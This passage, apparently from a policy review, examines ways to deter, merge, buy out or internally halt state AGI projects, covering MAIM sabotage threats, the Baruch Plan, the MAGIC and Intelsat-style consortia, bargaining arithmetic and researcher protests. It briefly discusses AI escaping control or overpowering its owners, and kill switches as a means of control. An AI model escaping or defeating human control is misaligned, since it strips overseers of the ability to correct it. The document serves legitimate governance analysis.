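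Rivals also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would be a usable red line, and that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors would clearly justify disruption. But people are likely to hand research over to AI gradually, and Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents are arguably an early stage of this already. A government could leave a few researchers nominally in charge and deny that it had crossed the line.

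David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if those projections proved too optimistic. They also argue that a line need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

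The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because a country gains little in peacetime from attacks that come close to provoking a nuclear response. AI developers gain from every step towards automated research, so if the limit were vague, they would constantly test how far they could go.

### Doing enough damage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objections that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller first raised in a commentary for RAND, an American research institute. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a threat to destroy a country's whole AI industry. But a saboteur would have less to destroy if one project were far ahead of the rest, and merging a country's laboratories might create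 such a project.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the damage would last even then, since the owner could rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. A delay like the one Stuxnet caused in Iran might matter more in AI, because it could let the attacker catch up or give governments time to negotiate. But to prevent AGI, the attacker would have to keep sabotaging a target that learned from each attempt.

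A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense if the aim is to keep a balance of power, but theft works against preventing AGI because two governments would then have the model instead of one.

State backing makes a project harder to sabotage. A government can put a laboratory on a military base, disconnect it from outside networks, build several copies and protect them with its armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if countries hardened their projects in these ways, deterrence would come to depend on "ballistic attacks". Milder forms of sabotage would no longer work, so a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a major war.

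Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money that could go to research, so a threat slows a rival even if nobody carries it out. They also think that a rival who hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both points are reasonable, but a superpower can afford hardening more easily than a company can, and it might harden a laboratory simply to prevent theft.

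### When a threat is credible

A government has reason to carry out a threat only if it expects to lose less by attacking than by doing nothing. Let p be the chance that the attack stops the project, L the loss that the attacker would then avoid, and C the expected cost of retaliation. The threat is credible only if:

p × L > C

Suppose a government would lose 100 units if a rival came to dominate it, and it thinks the rival's project has a 50% chance of leading to this, so L is 50. An open attack has a 40% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, in which the attacker would lose 150 units. The attack's expected benefit is 0.4 × 50 = 20 and its expected loss is 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the threat is credible, though not by much.

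The next table varies these invented numbers. For covert sabotage, it assumes a 2% chance of nuclear war:

| Situation | p | L | p × L | C | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on an exposed project | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| The same, but the attacker sees only a 20% chance of domination | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 15 | No |
| Open attack on a hardened project | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 15 | No |
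| The same, but the attacker sees an 80% chance of domination | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Covert sabotage of an exposed project | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Covert sabotage of a hardened project | 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 3 | No |

Covert sabotage is relatively safe, so it can be worth threatening even if it fails nine times out of ten. Once the rival hardens its project, the attacker's threat is credible only if the attacker is almost sure that it is about to lose everything, and it would have to judge this late and from poor information. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect war to be most likely if an intelligence explosion is clearly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

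The expected harm from retaliation is probably the weakest point in the case for MAIM. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking retaliation. Past attackers of nuclear programmes seem to have worried little about retaliation, but their targets did not yet have nuclear weapons.

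Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project anyway. An anonymous attacker faces less retaliation, but it cannot easily tell its victim what it must do to avoid the next attack, and the victim may blame the wrong country.

### Whether a credible threat would make a rival stop

A government might believe a threat and still continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning of people who favour a race in a simple game, in which each country gets 3 if neither races and a country that races alone gets 4. Suppose that the other country restrains itself but sabotages any racer, succeeding with probability p and leaving the racer with a payoff of s. Racing is then worth 4(1 − p) + ps on average. This is less than 3, the payoff for restraint, only if:

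p(4 − s) > 1

If successful sabotage leaves the racer with a payoff of 1, a chance of success above one in three is enough to deter it. If sabotage only returns the racer to 3, the payoff it would have had by holding back, then even certain success would make restraint no better than racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers only to show which outcomes each side prefers, so the exact threshold means little.

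The second case resembles an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who argue that a government would lose its programme whether it gave in or suffered a successful attack, so it might as well continue. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would harm a determined rival enough to deter it. A saboteur could threaten something worse than the loss of the project, but this would raise the risk of war.

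Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival it failed to deter. The threats would push the rival towards less risky methods, force it to spend money on defences, and reveal its intentions to other governments. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but it gives less support to the prediction of a stable standoff. They do doubt that any government would continue once it understood the response it faced.

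### The danger of preventive attack

The three RAND critics' most serious complaint is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough it could not clearly recognise, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so a government under threat has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

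Hendrycks and Khoja say that this objection applies to racing to superintelligence in general. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clear communication would reduce the temptation. They also think that a state bidding for dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. Few governments see it that way yet. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

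In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might lead a government to launch a preventive attack. They rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that they find an attack most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

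Clark sees a dilemma in this finding. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant isn't a sensible policy. Campaigners for prevention face the same problem. They have to persuade governments that AGI is dangerous enough to stop, but a government may take this to mean that AGI would give a rival a decisive advantage, and start planning a strike instead of negotiating a treaty.

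Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. Leaders might also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. In a paper collected in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government act hastily in a crisis.

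The three risks in the paper's title are war, the United States losing the race, and humanity losing control of the winner's AI. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. A public threat of sabotage might have the same effect, since Chinese leaders would learn from it that Washington expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power.

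### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr would replace MAIM with a formal promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up with Chinese progress, watch it closely, and make its own AI industry hard to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of it. He argues that this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side knew that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

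These plans might well make war less likely, but they would make a state project even harder for outsiders to stop. Frelinger and Mueller say openly that they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Wildeford and Delaney mention a more aggressive alternative, in which the United States hides and hardens its project and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks it. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without well-coordinated red lines.

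The choice between threatening projects and protecting them depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and to affect some fields long before others, so that no country gains complete dominance at a single moment. That would give rivals less reason to sabotage each other. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the recursion, a project protected against sabotage could give its owner a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

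Mazarr's view would not reassure people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because a system that improves gradually in a protected laboratory could still escape. MAIM would reassure them more, but only while the major powers leave their projects open to attack. A government that knowingly accepted that vulnerability would already be closer to accepting inspectors.

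## Merging rival projects or paying states to stay out

Threats and chip controls make an AGI project riskier or harder to continue. Governments can also encourage a rival to stop by offering it a share in a joint project or paying it to give up its own. The United States tried something similar with atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, an international Atomic Development Authority would promote research and be the sole owner of atomic technology. The Authority would also control every activity dangerous to world security, according to Atomic Archive's *The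 Manhattan Project*.

The committee wanted international ownership because it did not trust inspectors to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If the authority alone were allowed to run dangerous plants, a government caught running one would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. In return for giving up this work, countries would share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

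*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister to his government, reproduces the American terms. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its technical knowledge only after a system of control was working, with punishments for violators. Baruch also insisted that no country could use a veto to escape punishment. Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, a report from that month, says delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic".

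The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the authority would decide by majority vote and that the United States controlled the majority. That account favours the Soviet side, but the objection was reasonable. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

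Each government asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they knew whether inspection worked. The United States also exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. He evidently valued having his own bomb more than a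 share in the authority's reactors.

### A monopoly on advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a similar monopoly for AI. Governments would sign a treaty to set up the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above a limit everywhere else (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP) and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. As with Baruch's atomic plants, inspectors who found a larger run outside MAGIC would not need to work out what it was for.

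MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest model at the time. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable systems; otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The consortium itself would therefore decide when to halt, and the paper sets out no voting rules for members to overrule it.

Members of the consortium would first receive scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, made with narrow AI systems. If the consortium later built safe general systems, members would share the profits. Countries that stayed outside or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

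*Taking control* (2023) also proposes that MAGIC help prevent anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI. A companion proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafts the ban on outside work, which would last until experts and policymakers were confident that people could develop such systems safely. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty.

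The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, tries to solve the problem of who controls the monopoly. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan for the Community in May 1950, and the authority was at work by August 1952.

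Several parties could halt development under the strategy. The organisation could withdraw access to its models and computers. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the hardware remotely, so a few governments could not protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. As a last resort, a single state could fire missiles at the data centres, which the organisation would place far from cities. This keeps MAIM's threat of sabotage but directs it partly at the members' shared project.

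Members would get approved uses of the organisation's AI, knowledge of any technology it invented, and a quota of computing power that took population and need into account. A state that broke the rules would lose these benefits in stages. If it seized the hardware in its territory, the others could use the remote switches or attack.

To bring this about, France, Britain and other European countries would form a first coalition and warn that they might intervene against anyone who developed AGI outside a cooperative framework. The strategy's author expects the coalition to use warnings, trade restrictions and sabotage long before any missile strikes, and doubts that the United States would answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons, because France could retaliate in kind. Relying on American restraint in this way is a large risk. The author is also unsure whether the overall approach would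 do more good than harm.

The European precedent suggests that a merger could happen quickly, but it gives less reason to expect one between rivals. France and West Germany had recently been enemies, but by 1950 both depended on American protection against the Soviet Union. The United States and China have no common protector, and both would find it hard to let 30% of the members switch off their data centres.

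### Shares in a project that goes ahead

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the system. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

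The Americans began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so they had to win over some allies. They obtained these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate later, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped their share at 40%. Members put in capital and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technology.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Members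 could also buy frontier chips, while countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders could therefore block a release but could not outvote the United States to stop a training run. Instead, their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

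This project would probably bring AGI sooner. It would pay companies to do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they otherwise would, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts the acceleration because a project far ahead of everyone else could pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead. The paper is labelled work in progress and only tentatively supports the idea.

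In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. Foreign governments, including rivals, could each own perhaps up to 20% of a company and vote as shareholders. The company's home country would regulate it and could shut down its most advanced work, but would promise not to seize it. To make that promise more credible, the company could spread its data centres across several countries and give foreign governments keys that, used together, would switch the centres off.

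This model does not oblige shareholders to give up their own AGI projects, and they could sell their shares. Bostrom says that a stake in an American company is not enough to make rivals stop now, though it might be if the danger of racing were overwhelmingly clear. He also notes that none of the international models would prevent competing projects by itself. The Soviet Union, for example, set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small.

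Open investment might make AGI harder to prevent. Bostrom wants political and business elites to own shares partly because they would then oppose confiscation. They would have much the same reason to oppose a permanent ban on the company's main product. The host government could still impose one, but doing so would anger investors at home and abroad.

Of the four AI proposals in this table, only MAGIC comes close to a halt:

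| Proposal | Owner | Who could halt the work | What members receive | What keeps them from leaving | Does it prevent AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International authority | The authority | Peaceful atomic energy | Punishment without a veto | It concerned atomic bombs |
| MAGIC | Treaty organisation | The consortium | Discoveries, later profits | Loss of AI chips | Yes, until the consortium can prove AGI safe |
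| Multi-Sovereign strategy | International organisation controls the computing power | The organisation, a minority of members, or one state by force | Approved AI and computing quotas | Cut-offs, remote switches and attack | Only during a pause |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and investors, with an American majority | The United States by vote, other founders by kill switch | Profits, votes and chips | Loss of AI trade | No, it changes who builds it |
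| Open global investment | Shareholders | The company or its host government | Profits and votes | Very little | No, it changes who owns it |

### Agreements and pledges without a merger

Rival governments could keep separate projects and still agree in advance on what any of them may do with AGI. Under one proposal, nobody would deploy an advanced system until its developers could prove that it was aligned, and governments would agree beforehand on which uses were acceptable. They might agree easily on cancer research but argue about fundamental physics, which could lead to new weapons.

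Whether this would prevent AGI depends on what counts as deployment. Under the proposal, deployment includes starting a training run that would probably produce advanced AI, so it would halt such runs until the two clauses were met. If deployment meant only releasing a finished model, each government could build AGI during negotiations as long as it didn't release it.

Two governments could enforce the agreement by each holding a lock on the other's data centres, much as some nuclear weapons will not work without a code from a higher authority. The proposal does not settle whether such measures would reassure them enough. It is also meant for a government that expects its rival to succeed within two years, which leaves little time to design the locks.

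A laboratory can make a simpler promise on its own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and it is still competing with Anthropic and Google.

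A pledge like this would reduce the pressure to cut corners near the end of a race. But it would give the leading project more staff and computing power, so AGI would probably arrive sooner. No government has made a similar promise, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to decide that the other shares its values.

### What a lagging state would need

Suppose a lagging state has a 10% chance of building AGI first. It values winning at 100 units more than losing to the leader, and continuing the race would cost it 3. Its project is then worth:

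0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7

It should accept any payment worth more than 7 to stop. More generally, if p is its chance of winning, V the value it puts on winning and c the cost of continuing, it needs at least pV − c. If it thinks the leader will keep its promise only with probability k, the leader has to promise more:

(pV − c) ÷ k

The next table keeps the cost at 3:

| Chance of winning | Value of winning | Payment needed if the promise is certain | Payment needed if the promise has a 50% chance |
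|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 200 | 17 | 34 |
| 30% | 100 | 27 | 54 |
| 90% | 100 | 87 | 174 |

A state with a 1% chance of winning has no reason to race, so it would stop without being paid. A state with a 10% chance can make a deal if the leader also values winning at 100, because removing the rival raises the leader's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to the leader. Any payment between 7 and 10 leaves both better off. But if the lagging state puts the probability that the leader will pay at k, the promised payment must exceed 7 ÷ k. When k is below 0.7, that is more than 10, so the leader would not want to keep any promise large enough to persuade the lagging state.

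Fear of a catastrophe could greatly reduce the payment needed for a bargain. If the lagging state thought that staying in the race added a 10% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100, its project would be worth 7 − 10 = −3, and it would do better to stop even without a payment. Bostrom thinks rivals might step back in essentially this situation.

The payments on offer look small beside these figures. Forethought would divide half of its 10% equally among the countries in good standing and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, China would receive about 1% of the project. If the whole project were worth 100, that share would be worth 1, compared with the 7 that even a 10% chance of winning would justify. China would also get cheap access to some models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and the option to buy more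 shares.

To prevent AGI altogether, somebody would also have to pay the leader. With a 90% chance of winning, it would want at least 87, which could not come from AGI's profits because nobody would be building AGI. MAGIC partly avoids this problem by offering the benefits of narrow AI. The leader would still need another reason to accept much less than its project seemed to be worth, most likely fear of the AGI it was about to build.

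### Whether the bargain would last

A merged project would itself be a state-backed AGI project, funded by several governments and perhaps without competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC's task would be to build safe systems, however long that took, and that a laboratory without rivals could wait. That is a good answer for people who want AGI delayed until it is safe. People who want a permanent ban would have reason to worry that governments had gathered the world's best researchers to work on what the ban was supposed to prevent. Those researchers would also strongly influence whether their own work counted as safe.

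Members might still run secret projects of their own, as Stalin did throughout the talks on the Baruch Plan. The usual reply is that governments could detect such projects by tracking chips, as in a verified halt. The Multi-Sovereign strategy adds that if one organisation held most of the computing power, a hidden project would be far behind it. This is persuasive while AGI needs huge data centres, but a merged project might discover how to build it with less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that some of MAGIC's safety research could make existing models much more powerful, so they would check every result before sharing it, even with members.

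The project would then depend on keeping its secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues propose keeping its computers off the internet, dividing staff into separate groups, and imprisoning anyone who leaks classified work. They cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as a precedent, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Bostrom expects spying to be an even greater problem for a project with staff from all over the world.

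The promise that the winner will share its gains is the hardest to rely on. If AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, it would no longer need its partners' money, chips or goodwill. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a milder example of the same problem. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Most have kept that commitment, but more than fifty years later, all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have nuclear weapons.

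Forethought would protect the partners with kill switches. It would also encrypt the model and give each founder a part of it, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These measures might well stop the United States from seizing a model that was not yet in use. But once the model was running in an American data centre, engineers might find a way to copy it or disable the switches. The earlier Forethought report leaves open whether anyone could technically enforce the commitments after one member had gained a decisive advantage.

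The Multi-Sovereign strategy relies partly on the expectation that the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, which would give its partners time to respond. Bostrom relies partly on property rights, which courts and investors already defend and which he hopes would hold up better than a new treaty. Both hopes are weakest if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because the winner might then be able to ignore both foreign armies and its own shareholders.

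A lagging state could reduce the risk by insisting on payment before anybody built AGI. It could ask for annual payments, or for data centres on its own territory that it could keep if the leader broke the agreement. But it could use the chips in those data centres to restart its own project, so the leader would want inspectors or a remote switch. The two governments would then have to agree on who gives something up first, which Baruch and Gromyko failed to do.

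## Changing a state project from within

Treaties, threats and payments influence an AGI project from outside. The people who work on the project or run it could also stop it themselves. Researchers could leave, leaders could change their minds, and the project's founders could write rules that make it easier to stop.

### Persuading researchers to quit

In 2022 a writer on an online forum argued that people who fear AGI should learn from Israel's efforts to delay Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has tried to persuade Iranian scientists to defect, and its strategists see value in delay even though Iran may eventually get a bomb. The writer reasoned that anyone who expects AGI to kill everyone, and doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, should value delay even more and try to persuade leading AGI researchers to stop. The writer proposed only peaceful persuasion, and another participant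 warned against imitating the killings of scientists attributed to Israel.

The writer had already tried this with EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models for anyone to use. Many of its members accepted the arguments about AI risk. The writer told them in their public chat that they were hastening everyone's death, and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing one of their technical posts had been a mistake, or that they were perhaps too fond of publishing impressive work. The group soon began trying to use its models for alignment research.

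This is weak evidence, as the writer more or less conceded. EleutherAI had hinted at the change beforehand, and its members were unusually sympathetic. Someone who knew the field warned that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those members' beliefs and would react badly to the same approach. The writer wanted an organisation that would test different approaches, talk to people more than once and help them find other careers.

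The most awkward objection is that the researchers who worry most about safety would leave first, and less careful people would then build AGI. The writer replied that good intentions matter little if the work speeds up AGI, and that nobody would tell Iranian nuclear scientists to stay to restrain their colleagues. But a careful AI researcher who stays might notice a dangerous flaw or persuade a laboratory to pause, whereas an Iranian scientist who stays cannot make a bomb safe for Israel. The writer allowed for this by counting it as a partial success if people kept their jobs but pushed their employers towards safety.

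A laboratory's losses would also depend on who left. It could probably replace most of its engineers within months, but losing the few people who know how to carry out its largest training runs could delay it considerably.

The objection that activists are far weaker than a state applies to persuasion too. A government can keep its researchers' names secret and hire people who believe in the project, and an activist who contacted one of the researchers might face an espionage investigation. Activists would do better to reach researchers before they join the project.

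### What happened when staff objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left late that year, when he learned that the Germans had given up. People usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, so his departure could hardly inspire others to do the same. The project did not slow down, and it tested a bomb less than seven months after he left.

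Rotblat later wrote that some of his colleagues had stayed because they were scientifically curious or wanted to finish the bomb before arguing about its use, while others had feared for their careers. AGI researchers may well have the same motives, and wanting to finish the system before arguing about its use is particularly dangerous if the finished system could escape control.

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously in 1939, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them.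 Truman probably did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The government heard from scientists through a panel of four physicists. The panel advised the Interim Committee, which in turn advised the president on atomic policy, and it supported using the bomb. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the four were not full members of the committee and that officials set up the panel partly to appease worried scientists.

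Neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition asked the government to stop making bombs, and production continued. Scientists had more success after the war, when their lobbying helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, but the commission went on to build many more bombs.

Google's employees had more success in influencing their employer. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published principles that, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, ruled out developing technology designed to cause harm or enable surveillance that violated international norms.

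After Google withdrew, other contractors continued the work on Maven, most prominently Palantir, which won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. There is little sign that the protest slowed the programme. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, and the letter that TechRadar describes shows employees in much the same dispute again in 2026. Staff can make one company withdraw, but a government that can hire another company loses little. Staff would have more power if only one company could do the work, but the government would then also have more reason to compel that company.

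The largest protest by AI researchers so far, if it counts as one, was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A few days later Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had signed.

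The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not threaten to quit or ask anyone to stop. This probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the letter, as Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

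OpenAI paused some training that summer, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter may still have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. Employees of a classified government laboratory could not have published such a letter with their names and employers on it.

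### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Leaders can stop a project much more easily than researchers can, if someone convinces them to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman try to convince them without asking them to put humanity before their country. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. These beliefs make a race attractive, but the paper argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that races.

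If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, rivals would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. Hiding the project might also avoid an attack, but it would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to have time to be careful. Preventing rivals from stealing the work would protect the American lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

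A country that escaped war might still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They argue that a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Sudden progress would also leave little time to develop new methods of control. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army.

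Even an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to the few people who controlled it. Americans who want to beat China in order to protect democracy might therefore destroy democracy at home, especially if they build the system quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather restrain itself as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the case for racing, which they reject. The table gives one country's payoff in each version. The numbers are only illustrative:

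| What the two countries do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 10 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A government in a trust dilemma does not need to be sure of its rival. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good if:

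10q ≥ 1 + q, or q ≥ 1/9

An 11% chance that the rival will hold back is therefore enough for the government to hold back too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the government would need a 50% chance. So when leaders think a race is more dangerous, they need less trust in each other and can accept less perfect inspections. Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that rational governments would hardly need to enforce an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

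### Leaders who expect to win

The argument depends on what leaders believe, and they may accept only part of it. Suppose a president values winning with a superintelligence he controls at 12, losing control at 0, and mutual restraint still at 10. If he thinks he has an 80% chance of keeping control, racing alone is worth 9.6 to him, and he would rather both countries held back. A modest increase in his confidence, to 90%, turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is then worth 10.8 and he would race even if he were certain that his rival would not.

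Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government builds superintelligence despite knowing the danger. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead if it stops. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10% risk.

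This decision could change if inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, or if the president took the danger of war seriously. If going ahead also carried an independent 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and stopping would be safer. Warning leaders about AI is therefore not enough if they think a rival will build it anyway.

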